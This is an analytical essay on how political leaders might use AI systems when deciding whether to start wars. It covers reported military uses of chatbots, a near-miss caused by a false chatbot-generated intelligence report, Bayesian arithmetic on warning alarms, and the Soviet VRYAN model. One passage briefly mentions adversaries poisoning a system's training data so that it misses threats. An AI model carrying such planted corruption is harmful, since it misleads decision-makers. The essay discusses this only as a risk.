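# Human–AI teaming in decisions to resort to military force

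## How states decide to use force, and where AI can enter

In human–AI teaming, political leaders and their advisers use AI systems while deciding whether their state should start using armed force. The people and the AI divide the work. For example, software might sift intelligence or forecast an opponent's response, while ministers weigh the results and make the decision. Armed forces already use AI heavily during wars, but researchers know far less about its role in decisions to start them.

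The resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force against another state or group. It covers full-scale invasions as well as single air strikes and raids to seize someone on foreign soil. The conduct of war is how the state fights afterwards, including which weapons it uses and which targets it attacks. The United Nations Charter of 1945 governs the resort to force, and forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. International humanitarian law governs conduct, and limits whom and what armies may attack. A state can obey one body of law and break the other, for example by unlawfully bombing a hospital during a lawful war of self-defence. The just war tradition of moral thought makes the same distinction between *jus ad bellum*, which concerns going to war, and *jus in bello*, which concerns fighting it.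 *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines the *ad bellum* principle of a "reasonable prospect of success", which holds that a government should not start a war that it has no decent chance of winning.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump's decision to attack was a resort to force. The choice of the thousand or so targets struck in the first 24 hours was part of the conduct of the war. So was whatever went wrong that day at a girls' school in Minab, where a strike killed 156 civilians by the count in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Public argument about military AI is mostly about conduct. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September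 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions about targeting. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have done more than any other academics to shift attention to the earlier decision about whether to use force. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe the move as one "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

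### From warning to decision

No government follows a fixed script, and the stages overlap, but most decisions to use force pass through something like the following.

A decision to use force usually starts with a warning. Intelligence agencies collect satellite pictures, intercepted communications, agents' reports and public material, from which analysts may judge that troops are massing or a ship is carrying illicit cargo. Someone must then work out what the adversary intends. The same troop movement can be an exercise, a bluff or preparation for an invasion, and the evidence rarely settles which. Agencies also disagree with each other. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller think they will probably develop their own AI systems, so a president in a crisis might face competing AI-generated assessments.

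The armed forces and diplomats prepare courses of action, which are the military and other options that advisers put before a leader. A military option needs forces, targets, and some estimate of losses and of the enemy's response. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how American commands handle targeting. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. One staff turns the database into a war plan and another writes the orders. Staffs can do much of this before anyone has decided to fight, so military planning blurs the line between deciding whether to use force and deciding how to use it. A leader who sees a detailed and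 promising plan may be more willing to approve it.

Government lawyers advise on whether force would have a lawful basis. The leader then decides, normally with a few ministers or advisers. The legislature's role varies widely between countries. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered strikes without a declaration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to notify Congress within 48 hours and, in principle, to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. The British government can legally go to war without a parliamentary vote, but in 2013 it dropped a plan to strike Syria after the House of Commons voted against it.

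Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 went through every stage: intelligence about weapons programmes, argument over Saddam Hussein's intentions, joint planning with the Americans, an opinion from the attorney general, the prime minister's choice and a vote in the Commons. The weapons did not exist, and a public inquiry later found that the government had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. None of the later stages corrected the mistake made at the warning stage, so this kind of failure can happen without AI.

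### What the software does

Most current AI rests on machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples instead of writing out rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A program trained on enough satellite images that people have labelled "tank" or "no tank" can sort new images. Forecasting works in much the same way, except that the examples are past situations and what followed them, and the output is a probability. The program learns correlations and need not contain any account of why things happen. Its accuracy can fall sharply when a new case differs from the examples.

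A large language model is an AI system that answers questions and writes analysis in ordinary language. Developers train it mainly by having it predict the next fragment of text across vast amounts of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions, and often connect it to search tools and databases. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are all of this type. Erskine and Miller stress that such models are built to produce probable text, not to find the truth, so a false answer is not a malfunction. They write that the models "always make things up", and sometimes the result matches reality. This is a fair warning about how the models work, but it is a poor guide to their reliability, because a system built on prediction can be right almost every time on one task and badly wrong on another. Its reliability on a given task can only be established by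 testing it on that task.

An AI decision-support system is software that gives people warnings, forecasts, options or recommendations but does not act on them itself. The label is broad enough to mislead, since press reports about "AI decision support" in a war are usually not about the decision to go to war. For example, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, applies the label to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that US forces use to identify targets and choose weapons.

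### Two routes to the use of force

Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could contribute to a state's resort to force. The first is automated self-defence, in which a system authorised in advance responds with force, or with a cyber attack, without a further human decision. Their examples are software that answers a cyber attack by itself, and underwater or aerial drones whose reactions to one another escalate into fighting that nobody ordered. The second is decision support, in which a system supplies predictions or recommendations and people still make the final decision.

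Governments have been wary of fully automating the highest-stakes decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States has pledged since 2022 to keep a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, meaning that nothing happens until a person authorises it. The pledge also covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, but an analyst who passes on what a machine has produced would meet this requirement.

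What follows is mainly about decision support, largely because it is compatible with every pledge that governments have made and can enter the process without anyone choosing to delegate a decision. Decision support may also converge with automated decision-making. Erskine and Miller note that once companies have built advisory tools into command systems, the technical conditions for automated escalation are in place.

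### What is publicly documented

The oldest evidence concerns forecasting, though none of it shows a leader acting on a forecast. Contractors have reportedly tested machine-learning tools for anticipating attacks, for which Erskine and Miller cite two published accounts. One is a 2023 article by the retired general Stanley McChrystal and Anshu Roy, the head of Rhombus Power, a national-security consultancy that makes such tools, so it is partly a vendor's description of its own product. The other, from 2024, describes how the United States built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. Forecasts of an adversary's aggression are relevant to starting the use of force because many such decisions begin with them, but the Taliban tool was used in a war that had been going on for years. Fortune (2024) described similar products on sale to US intelligence agencies, including a search product that Primer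 AI promised would "detect emerging signals of breaking events" in social media.

GenAI.mil is closer to an office assistant. The Pentagon launched the platform late in 2025 with a government version of Gemini, and Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) also lists Grok on the platform. OpenAI joined soon afterwards with a custom ChatGPT for analysing documents, generating reports and supporting research, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). The platform serves about three million people. It is not specific to starting or conducting a war, but it supports the kinds of tasks that produce briefings for leaders. Nobody has shown that it was used to write a paper on whether to use force.

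Venezuela is harder to classify. On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed sites in Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The same Journal article, citing people familiar with the matter, first reported that they had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Defense Department declined to comment, Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* later gave it some support, reporting that Anthropic officials had learned only after the raid that the military had used their tools to plan it. The raid was itself a resort to force, but the reports connect Claude only with the operation, not with the decision to launch it.

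Two original reports cover the use of Claude in the US campaign in Iran. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. The command declined to comment on specific systems. The Washington Post then reported, in a story carried by The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), that Claude was part of the Maven system, which was supplying targets and ranking them in real time. Accounts conflict on what Claude itself contributed. Sources in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets, whereas Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps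 Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets.

All of that concerns the conduct of war, except possibly the simulated battle scenarios, which could help a president decide whether to attack at all. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation, relays the Journal's findings as describing work "in the lead-up to" the strikes, which suggests advice before the decision. The Journal's own wording is less specific, describing what the command uses the tool for without saying that anyone took a simulation to the White House. O'Connor writes that the administration put "an unprecedented level of faith" in automated systems when Trump gave the order, but the evidence in his article is about targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom he interviewed, said that these systems do not address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes bring strategic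 success.

There is no publicly confirmed case of AI advice informing a decision to start a war. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such deliberations are secret. Even the Venezuelan story took six weeks to become public, and then only through unnamed sources.

The closest example is an episode from the spring of 2026, which CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, before officials examined the report more closely. As Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells it, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence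 about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

CNN's story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to their account. If it is right, it matters more here than the Iran reporting, because boarding the ship could have meant using force against a country the United States was at peace with. The mistake entered at the warning stage, as it had over Iraq. It entered through one analyst's query to a chatbot, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a government or commercial system. By the time the claim reached people who could order an operation, it looked like any other intelligence report.

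### Four complications

Erskine and Miller describe four "complications" that AI may bring to these decisions. Machines may displace human judgement, causing adversaries to misread one another and conflicts to escalate by accident. People may defer to machine outputs (automation bias) and lose some of their own skills. Opaque systems may leave a state unable to explain or defend its choice to go to war. AI systems may also change the institutions that use them, including the chain of command.

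### Is direct use inevitable?

In 2024, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, the same two scholars judged AI's existing influence on decisions to start wars to be "limited and indirect", but argued that more direct influence was inevitable and probably near. In their 2026 article, they again call it "imminent and inevitable", but later concede that the proposal "remains speculative". They give three reasons for their prediction.

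People in responsible jobs in courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on AI, so people in war rooms will too. But their willingness to use it doesn't show that it would be good at helping decide whether to use force. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. A hospital can check a program that reads scans against thousands of later diagnoses. A government rarely decides whether to go to war, faces different circumstances each time, and never finds out what would have happened had it held back. Officials can still adopt AI that performs poorly. An aide can ask a chatbot about Tehran's intentions even if nobody has tested it for that purpose, and the analyst in the Chinese ship episode seems to have done something similar.

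Rivalry between states also creates real pressure to adopt AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when more than 1,300 AI workers called on the United States to slow development, people inside the Trump administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead that they put at about six months. Yet the advantage commanders claim for AI is mostly speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised it for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Such speed is valuable in targeting, but a government considering whether to start a war often has weeks and gains little from deciding in seconds. Minutes do matter under an apparent nuclear attack, but the rivals have promised to keep that decision in human hands. Those promises, which Erskine and Miller themselves report, are good evidence that competition alone does not determine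 how far a state will go. However, they only restrict delegating the decision to a machine, so a president could still read a machine's forecast before making it.

The third ground, new in 2026, is commercial. Late in 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply models for US defence work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons. Palantir said that its partnership with Anthropic would help "officials in their decision-making processes". Erskine and Miller conclude that algorithm-informed deliberation about war "has become part of a Big Tech business model". The deals show that companies are willing to sell, but they show less about how governments will use the models. Each government decides for itself what to use in cabinet deliberations, and the uses the companies advertised were mainly intelligence analysis, operational planning and air defence.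 The companies also differ over military use. Anthropic's insistence on some limits led to an open break with the Pentagon in February 2026.

Whether the prediction holds depends on what "direct" means. If it means only that leaders read material AI has helped to write, the prediction is almost certainly correct, and it may already have come true unnoticed, since millions of defence staff use GenAI.mil. If it means that leaders see a system's own forecast or recommendation and weigh it when choosing between war and peace, the three grounds make this likely in some states but don't make it inevitable in any. A government that accepts such influence as inevitable has little reason to consider keeping these systems out of the decision, and will consider only how to live with them.

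## What an AI system can contribute to the deliberation

An AI system could make forecasts, recommend actions, raise an alarm, imitate an adversary, find flaws in the advisers' reasoning, or detect that a general is sleep-deprived. Programs for these tasks need different data and fail in different ways, and one that does a task well may be useless at another.

### Six jobs

A warning system analyses observations such as satellite pictures, radio traffic and ship movements, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like preparation for an attack. People then have to decide whether to believe the alarm and what to do. A missed attack soon becomes obvious, but a false alarm is harder to recognise because an adversary who planned to attack and then decided against it leaves much the same evidence as one who never planned to. The main attraction of these systems is that they could give leaders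 more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it did so. That depends on how leaders use the extra time, because a government that mobilises on an early but mistaken warning gives the other side a real reason to mobilise too.

An AI system can estimate the probability of an event that someone asks about, such as an adversary attacking shipping within a month of an air strike. It bases the estimate on comparable past cases and the facts of the present one. If the estimate is 30%, leaders still have to decide whether they can tolerate that risk. A single outcome cannot refute the forecast, because a 30% chance allows for either result. Checking the system's accuracy requires many forecasts. Of the events it rated at 30%, about 30 in 100 should occur.

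Modelling the adversary means predicting how a particular leadership would interpret a move and respond to it. An AI system can use speeches, military doctrine, past crises and intelligence to list likely responses, or a language model can play the foreign leader in conversation. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the US military to use language models to understand escalation pathways, although he thinks that reducing the human role in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise expects AI mainly to affect how people think about escalation and bargaining. Errors are hard to spot because a fluent imitation of a foreign leader sounds convincing whether or not it is accurate. Plausible responses are enough for advisers who want to hear possibilities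 they had overlooked, but predicting what the real leader will do requires evidence that advisers rarely have.

A system that generates and ranks courses of action needs an objective, the state of both sides' forces, geography, weather and some estimate of the enemy's reaction. It returns a list of options, perhaps with scores. The leader still chooses, but somebody has already set the objective and the weights used in the ranking, such as how many extra casualties to accept for a shorter war. If a contractor or a staff officer set those weights, they have made part of the leader's judgement. Options missing from the list are also less likely to be debated than bad options on it.

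Advisers can also use software to challenge the team's reasoning. They give it a draft assessment or plan, and it returns objections, overlooked evidence and other explanations of the same facts. People decide which objections deserve an answer. The system can fail by approving a bad draft, or by producing so many trivial objections that people stop reading them. Staff can check for the first failure by putting a known error into a draft and seeing whether the system finds it.

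A fatigue monitor uses heart rate, hours of sleep, reaction times and perhaps the wording of the wearer's messages to detect signs of exhaustion and alert the wearer, who decides whether to rest, hand over their duties or postpone a meeting. Researchers can compare the alerts with ordinary tests of alertness at any time.

Fatigue monitors and error-finders are fairly easy to test, but they have the least bearing on the choice between war and peace. Hardly anyone can test forecasts of how an adversary will respond, which bear on that choice directly.

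### How support shades into deciding

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has a standard way of describing this division of work. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing and acting, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely operated undersea vehicles.

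At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much it reports to people afterwards.

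An AI decision-support system does not act, so it goes no higher than level 4. Even within that limit, the person's role can shrink considerably. At level 2, a president compares all the options that the staff and the software can generate. At level 4, the president accepts or rejects one proposal and has to ask for the others. Government policy could describe both as a human decision with AI support.

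An AI system can also influence the choice less obviously, through the analysis that precedes it. In their four-stage model, Parasuraman and his colleagues thought that designers could heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information if the system was reliable enough, but should keep automation of the choice low where mistakes would be serious. This advice is sensible for air traffic controllers, who can often see from the radar that the analysis is wrong, but it protects a national leader less well. In the Chinese ship episode, as CNN reported it, a chatbot did the analysis, but no software recommended boarding the ship. Once the analysis pointed to "nuclear components", the choice of action more or less followed.

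People can also move up the scale without anyone changing the software. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, reject the common inference that people and AI will perform better together because each has abilities the other lacks. How well people use their abilities depends on the conditions, and they think fast, AI-driven fighting will overwhelm people. They expect overloaded staff to approve recommendations in bundles, skip required checks, or change the settings so that more cases go through automatically. They cite an Israeli user of Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target.

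Their argument is about fighting, and only part of it applies to a cabinet considering war, which faces one enormous decision rather than thousands of small ones and can usually adjourn. But that decision also bundles smaller ones. A leader who approves a campaign plan approves hundreds of judgements at once, about targets, timing and the enemy's likely reaction, and has no practical way to examine each. Human staffs have always bundled judgements in this way, but with AI there may be no officer who made a given judgement and can explain it.

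### Is the software a teammate?

The phrase "human–machine teaming" first spread in military writing about robots and pilotless aircraft that operate alongside people, but it is now used much more broadly. Atlantic Council (2023) proposes that it also cover algorithms with no physical form, which would make an analyst using a chatbot a human–machine team. Such algorithms account for the overwhelming majority of human–machine interactions.

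"Human–AI teaming" is a fair description of an arrangement, but calling the AI a "teammate" claims more. A human teammate shares the aim, stands to lose if the venture fails, can usually say "I don't know", and will have to answer for bad advice. Software does none of this reliably. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* runs into this difficulty when it describes the team's agency as "the sum of human and artificial intelligence" but also holds that AI has no human will and arguably cannot understand it. If war is an attempt to impose one's will on an opponent, as the article itself assumes, then the AI half of the team does not understand what the team is doing.

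Designers could try to close the gap by making the software behave more like a colleague. An article in War on the Rocks warns that this is harder than it sounds, because human interaction is cultural and social as well as psychological. Success might also be worse than failure, because people give the benefit of the doubt to an adviser who sounds like a trusted colleague, and a program can sound like one without being reliable. Calling the software a "tool" is also misleading, since most tools do not choose which options their user sees. It seems best to call the arrangement "teaming" without calling the software a "teammate".

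### Vold's case for supporting intuition

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a case for using AI systems in deliberations about whether to resort to military force. She presents it as devil's advocacy, reasoning that if nobody could name a benefit, the known risks would be enough to rule out using them.

She begins from the fact that political leaders depend on senior commanders to tell them which military options exist, how risky each is and what would probably follow. She argues that commanders reach these views largely by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Her evidence is a 2022 study by Sjøgren, who interviewed 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers. The interviews were about planning operations, so they support the claim about military advice better than any claim about whether a war is wise.

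Vold then defends intuition. It is fast, takes in a whole situation at once, and lets experts pick out what matters, as when a radiologist recognises a disease at a glance. It also fails in predictable ways. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, give too much weight to whatever is vivid, and judge less well when tired. Psychologists have catalogued more than 200 such biases. Vold concludes that because these errors are predictable, software could correct for some of them while the commander still makes the judgement.

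Vold's defence of intuition is the weak point in the argument. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have had long practice with good feedback. Vold accepts that intuition is specific to a field and develops where it is safe to fail. A general may have planned dozens of operations, but few generals have advised on starting more than one or two wars. Their intuition about whether a landing will succeed may therefore be real expertise, but their intuition about whether a foreign government will back down is probably a guess, even if software sharpens it.

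Vold proposes three uses, which are not equally promising. One is software that could limit the number of courses of action a staff develops. A US Army handbook from 2023 permits a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one, usually chosen by intuition. Vold imagines a system that compares many possible options with the terrain, weather, forces and civilian population, and ranks those that fit the mission. When she asks whether the data exist, she mentions satellite maps, weather feeds, population records and the military's knowledge of its own forces. She lists the enemy's forces among the inputs but does not say where equally good data on them would come from. A shorter list also does not always help a leader who has a few days to decide. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy's advisers talked mainly about air strikes, and the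 blockade he chose won support over the following days. Software that narrowed the options on the first day might have left only air strikes.

Vold's second proposal is to help commanders build mental models, the simplified pictures of a situation that people use to reason about it. A system trained on doctrine, field manuals and past battles could draw diagrams and show how one manoeuvre affects another. She cites evidence that diagrams help people learn when they highlight important structure. This proposal requires less of the software, because a diagram can be useful without predicting anything. But a diagram can also mislead, since every model leaves something out and a good-looking diagram doesn't show what is missing.

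Fatigue tracking is the most modest of the three and has the best prospects. Vold recalls that reporters described the president's advisers in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 as having "eyes puffy from lack of sleep". Smart watches and rings already measure much of what such a system would need, but Vold notes that tracking without real consent would amount to surveillance, and suggests keeping the data on the wearer's own device. Foreign intelligence services or cabinet rivals would also want a record of a defence minister's sleep and stress.

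Vold claims only that these benefits are possible, which is about as much as her argument establishes. She expressly declines to endorse the technology and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Empathy with an adversary

Vold is mostly concerned with military judgement and largely leaves aside the task of understanding an opponent. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, focus on this task, which requires empathy. Empathy here means working out how a situation looks to an opponent, including whether the opponent is acting out of fear. It doesn't require sympathy. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their paper, they argue that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help leaders sort out an adversary's possible motives. They also stress that a machine cannot experience fear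 or trust, so it should complement human judgement and not replace it.

American intelligence analysts needed this kind of help in the early 1980s. Soviet spokesmen were accusing the United States of preparing a nuclear first strike, and Soviet forces were taking unusual precautions. In two 1984 estimates, the analysts stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed Soviet talk of one as propaganda. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that the evidence had never supported such certainty. One reason for the certainty, according to a CIA historian in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, is that outside observers could not imagine the United States starting an unprovoked nuclear war, so they could not believe that Soviet leaders imagined it.

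The Board recommended a remedy that software could assist. Analysts should write out each major explanation in full: the Soviets are bluffing, fighting among themselves, or afraid. They should then give each one two weights, the probability that it is true and the damage if the United States wrongly rejects it. In 1984 a reasonable analyst might have rated "afraid" the least likely of the three and still have seen that ignoring it was by far the most dangerous mistake. A language model can draft the "afraid" explanation in seconds, without the career concerns or patriotism that might make an analyst reluctant. This detachment helps only if someone asks for the explanation that decision-makers don't want to hear, and the draft may be poor. A worried adviser could just as easily use the model to generate a vivid account of an enemy about to strike.

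### Machines predict, and people still have to judge

The main theoretical case against expecting much from these systems comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in a missing fact, such as whether a convoy is carrying missiles, and judgement determines what to do about it given one's goals and values. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has reduced the resources needed for prediction. They say this makes the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on more valuable, though both may be lacking in war.

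Suppose a system estimates that an air strike has a 70% chance of destroying a weapons plant and a 20% chance of provoking missile attacks on the attacker's cities. More data cannot show whether destroying the plant is worth that risk, because the answer depends on how much the government values the lives at stake, its alliances and its reputation, and ministers will disagree about that. A formula for trading these against one another would be its writer's judgement, made before the details of the crisis were known. Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* opens with a related point from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz about models of war in general: commanders who have to fall back on talent will find themselves outside the model.

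The data are thin as well. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic list, counts fewer than a hundred wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and most of those governments faced nothing like a modern crisis. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revives a 1980s objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas argued that nobody could write dependable software for a battle whose conditions could not be reproduced beforehand, against an enemy who could change its weapons' characteristics on the day. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. They would also have few chances to repair a system that advises on starting wars.

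An intelligent opponent can also change the evidence. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become attractive targets as armed forces rely more on AI. An adversary might slip false examples into a system's training data so that it never classifies a certain type of vehicle as a threat. More simply, it might stage what the sensors see. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt repeatedly mobilised and exercised its troops along the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise. A program trained on the earlier months would also have learned to treat such build-ups as exercises. People fall for such tricks too, but when a program applies one learned rule everywhere, an adversary only has to find a way around that rule.

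There are two sound objections to this argument. Human experts also work from thin data and face deception, so a machine's poor forecast might still be better than the human forecast it replaces. The argument also shows only that people must supply judgement, not that the people making the decision will supply it well. These objections leave machine forecasting as a possible aid, to be compared with human forecasts wherever both can be scored. They do not show that better prediction can tell a government whether to fight.

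### What an alarm is worth

Warning requires considerable judgement, as some arithmetic shows, even though it seems to involve little besides prediction and so to be the task that best suits a machine.

Imagine that an adversary attacks in 1 week out of 1,000. A warning system catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. These are invented figures, and generous ones. In 100,000 weeks there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 95. There would also be 99,900 quiet weeks, and 2% of them, or 1,998, would bring a false alarm. Of 2,093 alarms in all, 95 would be real, so an alarm means about a 4.5% chance of attack. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

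$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.045$$

An official who knows only that the system "catches 95% of attacks" may think an alarm means an attack is almost certain. After an alarm, the risk is about 45 times higher than before, but still only 4.5%. That is enough to justify recalling staff from leave and rechecking the satellite pictures, but striking first would be a terrible decision, because about 95 in 100 such alarms are false.

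The result moves a great deal with the chance of attack before the alarm sounded.

| Chance of attack that week, before the system reports | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 20 | 71% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 4 | 94% | 1.7% |

The same alarm from the same software can therefore mean "probably nothing" in a calm year and "probably war" in a crisis. For a decision like this, the starting figure comes mostly from people's political judgement. If they overestimate the other side's hostility, the alarm will magnify their mistake. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes three close calls that began with such alarms: an American one in 1979, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. In the 1983 case, Soviet satellites reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged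 the report false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. The satellites could not supply that judgement about what was likely beforehand.

A crisis also raises the 2% false-alarm rate, because frightened states disperse aircraft, call up reservists and put forces on alert, and these defensive steps resemble preparations for an attack. If false alarms rose to 20% of quiet weeks and the prior chance of attack were 5%, an alarm would mean a 20% chance of attack, not 71%. Deception makes the table's risk figures for silence too low. If the adversary had learned to hide its preparations and the system caught only 20% of attacks, the risk after silence would be about 4%, barely below the 5% prior.

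Using two systems can help, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. With the original figures, alarms from two independent systems in the same calm week would raise the estimated probability of attack to 69%. If both systems relied on the same satellite feed or the same underlying model, the second alarm might add almost nothing. Erskine and Miller expect competing agency systems in the United States, and decision-makers could mistake agreement among those systems for independent confirmation.

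Finally, nobody would know that the system detects 95% of attacks. At one attack in 1,000 weeks, a government would wait about 19 years on average to see one attack, and about four centuries to see twenty. False alarms would arrive about once a year, far more often than correct warnings, so officials could estimate their rate fairly soon. But that estimate would also count as false any alarm that led officials to reinforce a border and so deterred an attack.

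### The Soviet model that scored the balance of power

The closest thing to a historical trial of machine warnings to a government's top leaders is VRYAN, a Soviet computer model whose name abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in a 1990 report, which the US government has since partly declassified. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model.

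VRYAN measured relative strength rather than watching for missiles, on the assumption that weakness would invite attack. It used a database of about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The model scored the Soviet Union's combined power against a value of 100 for the United States. The programme's experts thought the country would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, and by 1984 the score was 45.

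In this account, no calculation connects a VRYAN score with a probability of attack. KGB analysts instead assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. The history of the Cold War gave reason to doubt that assumption, because the United States had held a large nuclear lead through the 1950s without attacking. The score of 45 may have been a fair measure, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. But even with another 40,000 items, VRYAN could have measured the decline correctly and still contributed to a false warning.

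Meanwhile, the Americans were trying to keep Moscow uncertain about what they would do. Fischer, the CIA historian, describes US bombers flying towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turning away at the last minute, and naval exercises that evaded Soviet surveillance. Nobody has shown that these probes affected VRYAN's score, but they began in February 1981. That May, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the KGB chief Yuri Andropov briefed a closed KGB conference on the danger of war, and Andropov announced a worldwide intelligence alert, known as RYAN, to look for signs of American preparations. The alert relied on agents and embassy staff, and histories often confuse it with the VRYAN computer model.

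The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo a monthly report from the model, but the Board called the model's influence on Politburo thinking "not clear" and found no evidence that the Politburo had based contingency plans on it. The Board suspected that the approach appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, because it turned a confusing balance into a number. Fischer describes the KGB's own 1981 assessment as more of a storm warning than a hurricane alert, but says that the top political leaders put the chance of nuclear war higher than at any time in the Cold War. On that account, people made the analysis more alarming as it passed up to the leaders.

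People have disagreed since 1983 about whether the fear was genuine. A 1997 CIA study judged that those who believed it was real were closer to the truth than those who saw only scare tactics, and the Board had already reached the same view. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, which draws on East German and KGB files, reports that historians still disagree about how dangerous 1983 was.

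According to the Board's report, if the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a further sentence, which is partly redacted, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. If that is right, a score that was supposed to measure power also served as a recommendation, somewhere near level 4 on the automation scale, though nobody had labelled it as one. The Board's finding about contingency plans is evidence against any automatic link between the score and an attack. As far as the declassified pages show, the score never fell below 45, so the Politburo's response to a score under 40 was never tested.

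## How AI systems behave in simulated crises

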